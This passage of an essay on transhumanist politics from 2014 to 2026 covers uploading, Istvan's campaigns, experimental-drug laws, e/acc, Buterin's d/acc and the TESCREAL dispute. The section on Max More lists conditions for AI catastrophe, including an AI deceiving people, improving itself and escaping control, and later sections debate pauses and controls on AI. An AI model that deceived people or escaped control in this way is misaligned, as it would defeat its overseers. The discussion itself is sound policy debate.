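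Pontin had feared that a society without ageing would become mentally rigid, and there is some evidence for this objection from science. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported in 2019 that when a star researcher in the life sciences died early, outsiders published about 8% more papers in that person's field. In a letter printed in *Technology Review*, de Grey asked whether such rigidity would be worse than condemning 100,000 people a day to early deaths. It would surely be kinder to limit how long anyone can hold an office or run a laboratory. But the people who would have to pass such limits would often lose by them, and after a cure for ageing they could resist them for much longer.

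### Would an upload be the same person?

De Grey's repairs would leave a person with the same body and brain. Uploading might not, so it raises the question of whether the person survives, which ordinary life extension avoids. Suppose a machine scans Anna's brain, destroys it in the process and runs an exact simulation of it. The simulation remembers her childhood and insists that it is Anna. It would do so whether or not she had survived, so its claim cannot settle whether she did.

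On a psychological view of identity, Anna survives if someone has her memories, character and plans, and has them because she did. On a biological view, she is a living animal, and the scan kills her. A copying error would also make the psychological view awkward. If the machine left her brain intact and produced two simulations, all three people would remember being Anna, but they could not all be her, because they would be different people from one another.

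The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in such cases. On his view, Anna should care whether her memories and plans continue, and they do in all three. This view makes uploading more attractive, but many people find it hard to believe when they imagine lying in the scanner.

In 2010 the Australian philosopher David Chalmers thought a gradual upload had the best chance of preserving the person. Engineers would replace neurons one at a time with electronic parts that did the same job, until no biological neurons remained. If Anna stayed conscious throughout and noticed nothing, it would be hard to name the moment when she died. That is a good reason to prefer the gradual method, but it does not prove that she survives, because many small changes can add up to a large one. And if Pearce is right that digital computers cannot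 be conscious, the simulation would not be anyone, even if engineers made it gradually.

The WTA's survey question about uploading assumed that uploaded people would stay conscious, which philosophers dispute. Someone who thinks she has an even chance of surviving an upload might reasonably try it on her deathbed, when she has only days to lose. If she were 30 and healthy, she would be risking half a century of life and would do better to wait for de Grey's repairs.

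## 2014 to 2026: parties, public programmes and experimental longevity medicine

Therapies like de Grey's depend on lawmakers as well as biologists, because lawmakers decide which treatments clinics may sell and how much research taxpayers fund. Until 2014, transhumanists mostly argued about these decisions among themselves. Since then, one has run for office four times, others have helped loosen drug laws or opened clinics abroad, and Hughes has tried to win the political left over to his programme.

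### Istvan's four campaigns

Zoltan Istvan, a former reporter for the National Geographic Channel, founded the Transhumanist Party in October 2014 and became its candidate for US president in 2016. In his 20-point platform, he asked the government to classify ageing as a disease, to spend money on fighting cancer and heart disease instead of on foreign wars, and to do more about existential risks, among which he listed AI first.

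Classifying ageing as a disease could affect drug approval and insurance coverage. The FDA usually approves a drug for a particular condition, so a company that hopes to slow ageing has to test its drug against something like arthritis or heart failure. If regulators accepted ageing itself as a condition to treat, companies would have a clearer route to approval, and insurers would have more reason to pay for the drugs.

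On economics, Istvan borrowed from both sides of the dispute between More and Hughes. He promised free public education at every level and a basic income paid regularly to every American, because he expected robots and software to take most jobs within 30 years. He also promised a smaller government and an eventual end to individual taxes. These promises are hard to combine because a basic income is expensive. He named no amount, but $1,000 a month for about 260 million adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, more than 40% of current federal spending. He suggested that the payment could replace welfare and Social Security, but the average retired worker gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security, so replacing it with $1,000 would halve that income.

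In 2015 Zoltan Istvan crossed the country in a bus shaped like a coffin and delivered a "Transhumanist Bill of Rights" to the US Capitol. Its second article would forbid, "under penalty of law", any cultural, ethnic or religious perspective that influences policy from impeding life-extension science. Many voters have religious reasons for their views on medicine, so the article would protect research by punishing people for ordinary political activity. Neither Hughes's democrats nor More's defenders of an open society could easily accept that.

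| Election | Office | Party | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | US president | Transhumanist | On no state's ballot; 95 write-in votes |
| 2018 | Governor of California | Libertarian | 14,462 votes in the primary, about 0.2% |
| 2020 | US president | Republican | 0.07% of the primary vote |
| 2026 | Governor of California | Democratic | Withdrew before the June primary |

According to Scientific American's *Turned Off by Trump and Clinton*, Istvan knew in 2016 that he could not win and hoped to raise interest in science. He got a lot of publicity, and he claims that tens of millions of people heard of the party. Very few of them voted for him, as would be expected for a candidate who was not on the ballot.

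At Vitalist Bay, a temporary "longevity city" in Berkeley, Zoltan Istvan told donors and journalists about the plans for his last campaign before announcing them publicly in April 2025. He promised a basic income and, within four years, a free or leased humanoid robot for every home in California. The state has more than 13 million households, so at a hypothetical price of $20,000 per robot, the robots would cost over $260 billion, more than California's general fund spends in a year. He called his platform "automated abundance" in an interview with Liron Shapira. Shapira also asked him about the risk of extinction from AI and whether he supported a global pause.

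### The party under Stolyarov

Gennady Stolyarov, a libertarian writer and actuary, has chaired the party since November 2016. He wrote *Death Is Wrong*, a children's book that presents death as an enemy to fight with medicine. In IEET's *Why Transhumanists Should Not Endorse the Two Party System*, he argued that the two main American parties are an obstacle to transhumanism and that transhumanists should work through independent organisations. Istvan apparently disagreed, since he went on to join three other parties.

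Stolyarov let members write the platform by online vote, and they adopted 82 planks in 2017. The party describes itself as a big tent, but it has had trouble keeping left-wing members. In June 2020 its presidential nominee, Johannon Ben Zion, left because he thought his technoprogressive beliefs were incompatible with the party. The Nevada Transhumanist Party's *Constitution and Bylaws* supports "maximum individual liberty" to innovate, which is close to what More wanted in 1996. From the left, *Against Hypocrisy* argues that one of the national party's planks on civil liberties will put off young Americans, about half of whom view socialism favourably.

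The party had about 880 members in May 2018 and over 4,800 by January 2026, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Few seem to be active. In April 2026, 43 members voted on whether to endorse Pete Karas, a Green Party candidate for Wisconsin's secretary of state, and 37 were in favour. The party's 2026 slate of five candidates is its largest ever, according to Independent Political Report's *United States Transhumanist Party Endorses Candidates in Arizona, Wisconsin*. One of them, Blase Henry, was running as a write-in candidate in Arizona after failing to qualify for the ballot.

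These numbers suggest that a separate party is a poor way to get transhumanist policies into law. Libertarians have had more success by asking existing legislators to change the rules on experimental drugs. The numbers are a weak measure of public support for longevity research, because American elections put small parties at a disadvantage and a voter who cares about ageing also cares about rent and schools.

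### How an untested drug reaches a patient

Suppose a company has developed a drug that kills worn-out cells, and Maria, a healthy 60-year-old woman, hopes it will slow her ageing. Under ordinary rules, she would wait for the following steps.

1. The company tests the drug in animals and asks the FDA for permission to try it in people.
2. In phase 1, researchers give it to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose.
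3. In phase 2, they give it to as many as several hundred patients and look for signs of benefit and common side effects.
4. In phase 3, they usually assign between 300 and 3,000 patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment.
5. The FDA reviews the results and approves the drug if its benefits outweigh its risks. Doctors can then prescribe it, and the company must keep reporting harms.

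Dying patients can sometimes get experimental drugs before they are approved. Under expanded access, a doctor asks both the FDA and an ethics board for permission to use the drug, and the FDA grants more than 99% of requests. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which removes both checks for people with life-threatening diseases who have run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial. The drug must have completed phase 1, and the company must be willing to supply it.

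That last condition partly explains why the act has achieved little. Companies often refuse requests because they have few spare doses or fear bad publicity, whereas the FDA rarely blocked access. Alison Bateman-House, a medical ethicist at New York University, told POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that right to try was "expanded access light", because it offers fewer treatments to fewer patients. It also produces less knowledge, because the act generally prevents the FDA from counting a patient's bad outcome against a drug when deciding on approval, unless the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety.

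Montana went much further, extending right to try in 2023 to people who are not dying and creating licences in 2025 for clinics that sell experimental treatments. Maria could go to such a clinic once the drug had completed phase 1, without waiting for steps 3 to 5. A doctor would recommend the drug, and Maria would sign a consent form and pay. The clinic would have to spend 2% of its yearly profit on helping Montana residents get experimental treatments.

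Doctors learn most of what they know about a drug from those steps. If 40 people took it in phase 1 and none came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 7%. If 3,000 people took it without serious harm, the rate would very probably be below 0.1%. Maria also learns almost nothing from phase 1 about whether the drug works. In an industry study of trials between 2011 and 2020, 29% of drugs that entered phase 2 went on to phase 3, 58% of those reached an application for approval, and 91% of the applications succeeded. Together, these rates imply that about 15% of drugs entering phase 2 are approved. Companies abandon some of the rest for commercial reasons, but many turn out to be useless or harmful.

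The clinic's own records would not show whether the drug works. If 1,000 people like Maria, each with a 1% yearly risk of death, took a drug that cut the risk by a fifth, about 39 of them would die over five years instead of 49. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten deaths, and people who can afford such clinics are likely to be healthier than average already. Researchers would need a large randomised trial to detect a benefit of this size, and fewer people will join one and risk getting a placebo if they can buy the drug.

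Montana's law is too new for its effects on patients to be known, but clinics that sold unproven treatments before it have harmed people. In 2017 the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported on three women with failing eyesight who had each paid $5,000 for injections of cells from their own fat at a clinic in Florida. The clinic treated both eyes on the same day, whereas a careful trial would have treated one eye first. All three women lost most or all of their remaining sight.

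Federal law also limits what Montana can do. It still forbids companies to ship unapproved drugs across state lines except for trials and a few other purposes, which do not include sale to healthy people. A company that supplied Maria's clinic from another state would be relying on the FDA not to enforce this ban.

The case for a special route is better when a treatment is designed for one person, because nobody can run a trial with 3,000 patients if only one has the mutation. Representative Harshbarger's office describes a bill that would extend federal right to try to such treatments for people with life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases, with review by an ethics board. But the existing system can also be quick. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy made only for him, which the FDA had authorised about a week after they applied.

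### Próspera and the Vitalists

Some libertarians would rather work outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, set up under a 2013 law that let such zones write many of their own rules. A fund run by Patri Friedman, the former Humanity+ board member, invested in it. A company there can adopt the medical regulations of a country on an approved list or propose its own rules. It must carry liability insurance, and a private arbitration centre settles disputes.

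This is the closest yet to the private law Bell described in 1991. If Anna had bought her memory implant in Próspera, she would have dealt with an arbitrator and an insurer, much as he imagined, but the zone's authorities would first have had to accept the clinic's rules.

The zone's best-known medical product is a gene therapy from the American company Minicircle. It costs about $25,000 and makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. In a 2022 study, mice given the follistatin gene lived about 32% longer, but a virus delivered the gene, and Minicircle does not use one. No large randomised trial has shown that the treatment lengthens human life. Liz Parrish, who ran for vice-president with Ben Zion's replacement in 2020, had taken a greater risk in 2015 when she went to Colombia for two untested gene therapies, and one person's survival cannot show whether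 they worked.

Próspera also shows how much private law depends on states. Honduras elected a president who had promised to abolish the zones, and in 2022 its Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law that allowed them. In 2024 the country's Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional. Próspera kept operating, arguing that Honduras had guaranteed its legal status for 50 years. It also sought almost $11 billion from Honduras through a tribunal attached to the World Bank, which governments had established by treaty. Landes and Posner's objection that private courts need public courts to back them applies here almost exactly.

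The Vitalists share the clinics' impatience, but Nathan Cheng and Adam Gries founded the movement with a broader aim, to make defeating death humanity's first priority. *Meet the Vitalists* describes Cheng telling an audience of about 80 that this goal should come above everything else in the social and political order. The movement certifies companies that share its aims and has worked on state laws that ease access to unproven treatments.

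Its methods are libertarian, but its creed is not, because a government that put defeating death above everything else would raise taxes for research and might well restrict smoking, fast driving and dangerous sports. More could not have agreed to that, since he rejected coercion even for the good of the whole. Singularitarians would also object to this priority, because a society that treats ageing as more urgent than anything else has a reason to take risks with AI.

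A few transhumanists have tried to combine early access with research. James Clement has paid for and supervised four small studies of treatments that lengthen healthy life in rodents, including the immunosuppressant rapamycin and concentrated plasma from umbilical cords. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to do as many small trials as possible, so that people interested in life extension "can decide to take the risk". Publishing such studies is better than selling a drug without collecting any data. They can reveal common side effects, but they are far too small to show that a treatment helps people live longer.

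### The technoprogressive programme

In November 2014, a month after Istvan founded his party, transhumanists at a conference in Paris issued the Technoprogressive Declaration. They held that human emancipation needs both technological progress and democracy, and that states should regulate new technologies well and make them available to everyone. They also called for a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong education for all, and urged transhumanists to work with other movements for social justice. Their declaration took Hughes's side on who should pay for enhancement, a question the 1998 Transhumanist Declaration had left open.

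Hughes presented an updated programme in September 2026 at a London conference that his institute organised with London Futurists. Hughes (2026) reports in *IEET News* that 140 people came. He sums up the agenda as fighting "technofascism", making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) a public utility, and securing a basic income, the longevity dividend and rights to bodily autonomy.

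Hughes's main opponents have changed since 2004, when he argued mostly against people like Kass and Fukuyama, who feared enhancement. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, Hughes (2026) attacks Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk, who want faster technology but, in his view, see democracy as an obstacle to getting richer. He calls their politics "technofascism". The term does not fit every libertarian transhumanist, since someone can support Montana's clinics without wanting a corporate monarchy. Hughes also blames the left, because he thinks that people who promise workers only lower consumption and stagnation leave it to the billionaires to offer hope.

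A public utility, such as a water company, has to serve everyone at a regulated price, whether the state or a private firm owns it. Applied to AI, this would stop a few companies from deciding who benefits. But an AI that can find weaknesses in computer networks, unlike clean water, is too dangerous to supply to everyone, so a regulator would have to refuse some customers or supply them with a weaker model.

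In an American basic income experiment with results published in 2024, researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who got $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less, so the payments did not make most people stop working. They also spent more, mostly on basic needs, but their health did not lastingly improve. The experiment cannot show how people would live if AI had taken their jobs, or how a government would pay for a programme that covered everyone.

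Bodily autonomy also conflicts with regulation. A libertarian can argue that Maria has a right to the drug because adults have a right to control their own bodies. In *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes limited this right to enhancements that an agency had found safe, so Maria must wait. His institute is planning a handbook on fifty policy topics, including clinical trial reform, so he apparently agrees that the present system could be better.

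### Consent, evidence and power

Technoprogressives can object that Maria's consent means little when nobody knows what she is consenting to. If she is warned only that a drug is experimental, she still does not know whether the risk of serious harm is one in 15 or one in 15,000. Her choice also affects other people. If thousands of customers take a drug outside trials, society bears the harm without finding out whether the drug works.

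Libertarians answer that she faces a serious risk whatever she does, because ageing will kill her if nothing else does. They add that little evidence is lost, because almost nobody runs long trials of treatments for ageing. A proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin partly supports the second point. It would follow about 3,000 people in their late sixties and seventies for six years to see whether the drug delays several diseases of old age. The FDA accepted the basic idea in 2015, but ten years later the organisers still had not raised all the money.

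But the metformin trial's organisers had the regulator's cooperation and lacked only funds. Metformin is off patent and costs pennies, so no company would profit from proving that it slows ageing, and a clinic in Montana would have no reason to pay for the trial either. This is a good argument for the public funding Hughes proposes. Early access would be easier to defend if clinics had to publish every patient's results and randomly choose which patients start treatment now and which start in two years, because those waiting would be a comparison group.

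Libertarians have an equally serious objection to public control of AI, and much of it can be drawn from Hughes's own speech, which warns that the far right is rising and that technology billionaires have allied themselves with it. If governments controlled the most powerful AI, whoever won the next election would control it, and that could include the people he calls technofascists. He could answer that an independent regulator, courts and an elected legislature can share control, and that private owners with friends in government are no safer. That is a fair reply, but safe public control would then depend on institutions that he believes are already under attack.

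Democratic control does not guarantee the policies that Hughes wants. Elected legislatures passed Montana's law and repealed Honduras's. If voters prefer early access over careful testing, he needs more than an appeal to democracy to show that they are mistaken. Libertarians depend on politics just as much, since their clinics exist only where a legislature has allowed them.

So far, influence has come more from lobbying and appointments than from votes. In 2024 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, announced a programme to find early measures of healthy ageing and use them to test drugs. The programme resembles a small version of the longevity dividend, but mainstream scientists had asked for such research for years, and technoprogressives can claim little of the credit. In June 2025 Jim O'Neill, a former associate of Thiel who had run the SENS Research Foundation,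 became deputy secretary of the US health department. He had said in 2014 that people should be free to use drugs that had proved safe, and that companies could prove later that the drugs worked. He could not make that the rule as deputy secretary, because only Congress can repeal the 1962 requirement that companies show a drug works before they sell it.

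## 2014 to 2026: longtermists, accelerationists and the TESCREAL label

While Istvan was touring the country in his coffin-shaped bus, other people from the early transhumanist groups were having much more success with the narrower message that AI might kill everyone. They took it to universities, donors and engineers, and rarely mentioned transhumanism.

### From the mailing lists to the institutes

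Bostrom, who had founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce in 1998, became the first director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His colleagues there included Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who had been active on the extropian list. Hanson became a research associate, and the institute sponsored the blog on which he and Yudkowsky argued about intelligence explosions. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong. It became the main meeting place of the rationalists, who try to reason with less bias and form more accurate beliefs.

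Effective altruism, which uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good, has different origins. Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, was influenced by Peter Singer's writing on famine. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity, at first to fight global poverty. But Ord already knew Bostrom, with whom he had published a defence of cognitive enhancement in 2006. They argued that anyone who opposed both raising and lowering human intelligence should explain why the present level was best.

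Through contacts like these, people who had never read a transhumanist mailing list learned of Bostrom's argument about unsettled galaxies. Ord and MacAskill helped turn it into longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1 million and became one of the first investors in the AI company DeepMind. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had approached him in 2010 around the institute's annual summit. The institute had therefore helped a company that wanted to build AI, although its own aim was to make AI safe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the field.

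Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought in larger donors after 2014. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety in January 2015 and co-founded OpenAI that December. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who had funded Yudkowsky's institute, led the first investment round in Anthropic in 2021.

Shared membership does not explain all of this funding. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund and co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2012 and declined to recommend it to donors. He later changed his mind about the danger from AI. Open Philanthropy, the funder he then led, granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, up to £13.4 million to Bostrom's institute in 2018 and $7.7 million to Yudkowsky's in 2020. Karnofsky's earlier criticism makes prior loyalty to Yudkowsky's institute a poor explanation for his change of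 mind.

### What the longtermists kept

The case became easier for outsiders to accept as Bostrom changed his vocabulary. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he used "crunch" for disasters in which people survive but never become posthuman. In a 2013 paper he replaced this with "permanent stagnation", in which people survive but never reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. A technologically mature civilisation could presumably create posthumans, but readers could now worry about stagnation without wanting to become posthuman themselves.

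Longtermists kept transhumanism's interest in a vast future and the fear of losing it. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) argues that keeping humanity as it is might waste most of its potential. But longtermists gave much less attention to individual survival, and cryonics almost disappeared from their public case. "Astronomical Waste" implied that curing ageing sooner was a minor concern. Effective altruists who cared mainly about people alive today also had an alternative to funding life extension, because malaria nets could save a child's life for a few thousand dollars.

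In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More online. According to Stellar Moments' summary, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Yudkowsky had some hope for making humans smarter, because many humans start out friendly and we could check whether they stayed that way. He imagined a hundred uploaded people, all "extremely paranoid", who would modify one of their number, watch for changes and proceed carefully. Yudkowsky now wanted uploading partly as a safer way to reach superintelligence, whereas extropians had wanted it for its own sake.

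### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, soon formed in opposition to the longtermists. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a May 2022 tweet by someone calling himself Beff Jezos. In 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He runs the chip company Extropic.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022, derives the movement's politics from physics:

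1. When energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation, and e/acc treats it as the origin of life.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, and turns it into entropy.
3. Evolution is a special case of this process, and intelligence is a faster one, because a thinking creature can find new resources within its lifetime.
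4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources go to those most useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. People should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe".

The physics supports much less than step 2 claims. Suppose a small system exchanges heat with its surroundings. A particular microscopic process is then e^(ΔS/*k*) times as likely as the same process running backwards, where ΔS is the entropy the process adds to the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10*k*, it is about 22,000 times as likely. This helps explain why processes that release a lot of heat rarely reverse. But the ratio compares a process only with its own reversal, so it cannot show that a large civilisation is more probable than a small one.

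Step 5 would not follow even if step 2 were true. In a comment on the post, one reader told a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will return to the ecosystem. We can agree that the nutrients will return to the ecosystem and still want the cancer treated.

The argument for markets is better and does not need thermodynamics. It rests on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, in which average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of an industry has no growth and the other half grows by 20% a year. Average growth is 10% this year and 10.9% next year, because the faster firms have become a larger share of the industry. If one half instead shrinks by 20% a year and the other grows by 40%, average growth is again 10% this year but 18.2% next year. If a regulator makes every firm behave alike, average growth no longer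 rises in this way.

Like More, the notes object that central planners know too little. They add that a corrupt person at the top can damage everything below, and that even total surveillance would not help, because people would still have to reduce what they saw to terms they could understand.

These are good reasons to let many firms experiment when each one can fail separately, but not when a single failure could kill everybody, because selection improves a population only if some of it survives. The notes predict that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, but they do not promise that humans would survive, and they tell readers not to be too attached to the human form.

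Much of this resembles extropianism because the two movements are connected. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a veteran of the extropian list welcomed e/acc as a strong dose of libertarianism. The table compares e/acc with extropianism.

| Question | Extropianism | Effective accelerationism |
|---|---|---|
| What should grow? | The abilities and lifespan of each person | The intelligence and energy use of civilisation |
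| Why? | People can then do and become more | The universe favours it |
| Why trust markets? | They use scattered knowledge and serve people with different goals | They select whatever is most useful to civilisation |
| What is wrong with central control? | Planners know too little and coerce people | Planners know too little and reduce variation |
| What happens to the human body? | Each person may improve it or leave it behind | Intelligence must move to other materials to reach the stars |
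| What about dangerous technology? | Develop it carefully, without holding it back | Let the market find uses for it |

The largest difference is that More put each person's freedom ahead of collective goals, whereas e/acc starts from civilisation as a whole and treats people as parts of it. An extropian could defend a person's right to live slowly and ignore every new technology, but the only reason the notes give for respecting that choice is that it adds a little variety.

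### Max More on AI

In a 2023 essay on AI risk, More emphasised what people might lose by stopping AI development. He borrowed a list of eight conditions for disaster, including an AI's ability to act in the world, deceive people, improve itself and escape control. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all eight would be one in 256. At 90% each, it would be 43%. Because the result depends so heavily on the assumed probabilities, the method alone is weak evidence of how likely disaster is. The conditions are also probably not independent, since an AI that can deceive people is harder to control.

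In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected that catastrophe could come by several routes, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between AIs. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a total risk of nearly 10%. More replied below the article that he had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities, and agreed that adding them made sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought his list of obstacles suited the specific scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone.

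More also denied wanting a race without safeguards. He would hold the makers and users of AI responsible through existing liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance. He opposed a central department for AI because he expected industry to capture it or its officials to block useful work, citing American nuclear regulation as an example. His position has the same gap as Bell's private law, because courts could not collect damages if everyone were dead.

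According to Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts*, More argued in late 2025 that two favourite precedents for a pause on AI both fail. These are the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and the ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In his view, those cases involved small, controllable systems and quantifiable risks, whereas AI is global, diffuse and uncertain. He may be right that AI would be harder to stop, but a danger that nobody can quantify may still be large. The proactionary principle also calls for objective forecasts, which More now seems to think are unavailable.

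In the January debate, he counted deaths from ageing among the harms of not building advanced AI, and warned that only a global authoritarian regime could stop it from being built. He also asked why many AIs with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand unfriendly goals would be no safer for people than a machine with one.

More expects slower progress than many of his old friends do. In *A conversation with Max More*, he told Prisco that he doubted current language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon, and that regulation and culture slow the adoption of new technology. During the debate he said that such models had done nothing truly novel, but AI has since proved important new theorems, which undercuts that claim. His doubts about timing also weaken his case against a pause, because if AI will not cure ageing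 soon, fewer people would die because of a few years' delay.

Sandberg, who thought the risks were real, took a position between the two. He compared safety measures to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but together they stop most accidents. He thought that nuclear weapons required control from above, that antivirus companies and friendly hackers could handle computer viruses, and that AI might lie somewhere in between. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be willing to bomb data centres in a country that refused to comply. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a self-declared member of the pro-AI camp, reports Vita-More's remark that the four had known one another for decades and were still "not aligned".

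### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given money to both the SENS Research Foundation and Yudkowsky's institute. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc" as an alternative to e/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expands the name as decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, provided the technologies do not also concentrate power.

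| Threat | Technologies he would speed up |
|---|---|
| Disease | Air filters, pocket virus detectors, monitoring of waste water, vaccines that local laboratories can make |
| Cyberattack and surveillance | Secure software, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it |
| False information | Prediction markets, and Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to social media posts |
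| Physical disruption | Solar panels, batteries and other equipment that works when central systems fail |

He illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. People already breathe filtered air, and their pocket detectors can recognise the virus within a day of scientists sequencing it. About 60% of people wear masks when the detector beeps and stay home when they test positive, which is enough to shrink the outbreak without any government locking down a city.

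Buterin thinks dropping any of his three conditions causes problems. Decentralised technology without a defensive advantage leaves everyone open to attack until some protector takes permanent power. Centralised defence fails when the central authority is the source of the danger. Defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and rewards whoever cheats.

Buterin has also kept some older transhumanist aims. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), on which Hanson appeared, was part of a one-day summit whose themes included brain technology and longevity. Much like Kurzweil, Buterin hopes that people and their machines will eventually form a superintelligence together.

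Buterin's hardest problem is that defensive technology might take decades, while superintelligence could arrive in about six years, according to AI safety researchers who spoke to him. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, reported that he rejected a pause, but by January 2025 he had described one that he would support if weaker measures proved inadequate.

Buterin's weaker measure is liability. He would first hold the users of an AI liable, then also the companies that deploy or develop it, because many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. He also suggests making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks. This would give a power company a strong reason to secure its network, though it seems harsh to bankrupt a small hospital because its staff could not keep out an AI.

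The stronger measure is a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer laptops, would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured company.

This would be less intrusive than a permanent ban, but it would centralise a great deal of power in an otherwise decentralised programme, since any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin replies that this capability would do little harm until an emergency. Verdon, who debated him in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), would presumably see it as the top-down control that e/acc exists to resist.

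### The TESCREAL thesis

Some critics think the disputes among these people matter less than what they share. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist forced out of Google in 2020, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means mainly Goertzel's modern version, which looks forward to merging with technology and spreading through space. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two chose the name while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics.

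In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that companies use the language of safety to evade responsibility for present harms. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

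They argue partly from intellectual ancestry. Julian Huxley, who wrote the 1957 essay, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 and wanted humanity to take charge of its own evolution. Later transhumanists replaced state breeding programmes with individual choice but kept the aim of producing better human beings. The similarity is real, but it is weaker as evidence of descent, since Max More says the later movement coined the word "transhumanism" independently. It also has little bearing on effective altruists who began by funding malaria nets.

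Another part concerns attitudes. In a 1996 email to the extropian list, Bostrom wrote that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and said the email did not represent his views then or now. His 2002 paper listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, as an existential risk, though he thought evolution was too slow for this to matter. Both facts support the charge that some leading figures took such ideas seriously, but they don't show how common the ideas are among the thousands of people who build AI today.

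The strongest evidence is the chain of careers and funding from Thiel, Tallinn and Musk to the AI companies. But a link between founders and an ideology does not show that the ideology makes their products discriminate. In Gebru's best-known research, from 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. These were ordinary products with a defined task, so bias can arise without any ambition to build AGI. The study does support Gebru's remedy, because the task was narrow enough for outsiders to measure the errors.

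### Replies and a test of the label

Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to Torres's earlier articles in 2023, before the paper appeared. They called the bundle a conspiracy theory that linked very different people through a few billionaires, and pointed out that socialists had also hoped to transform humanity with science. Hughes's surveys of the World Transhumanist Association found a left-wing majority, which supports their view of the movement's membership. The surveys are weaker evidence against a claim about the AI companies, because those members don't control what Thiel or Musk funds.

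Brennan replied more patiently in 2024, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, including that human minds are not unique and that intelligence should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice that American Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But it would be a mistake to infer that they share one programme, and Brennan thinks Torres makes this kind of mistake. An effective altruist, for example, can fear AI without any interest in becoming posthuman.

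Brennan also thinks Torres confuses thought experiments with plans. Some longtermist arguments seem to justify terrible sacrifices for a tiny reduction in existential risk, but philosophers usually treat these as paradoxes to solve, and effective altruists still fund help for people alive now. Brennan's last objection is that Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation. This is less relevant, because Torres's description of the bundle could be correct even if the alternative is unattractive.

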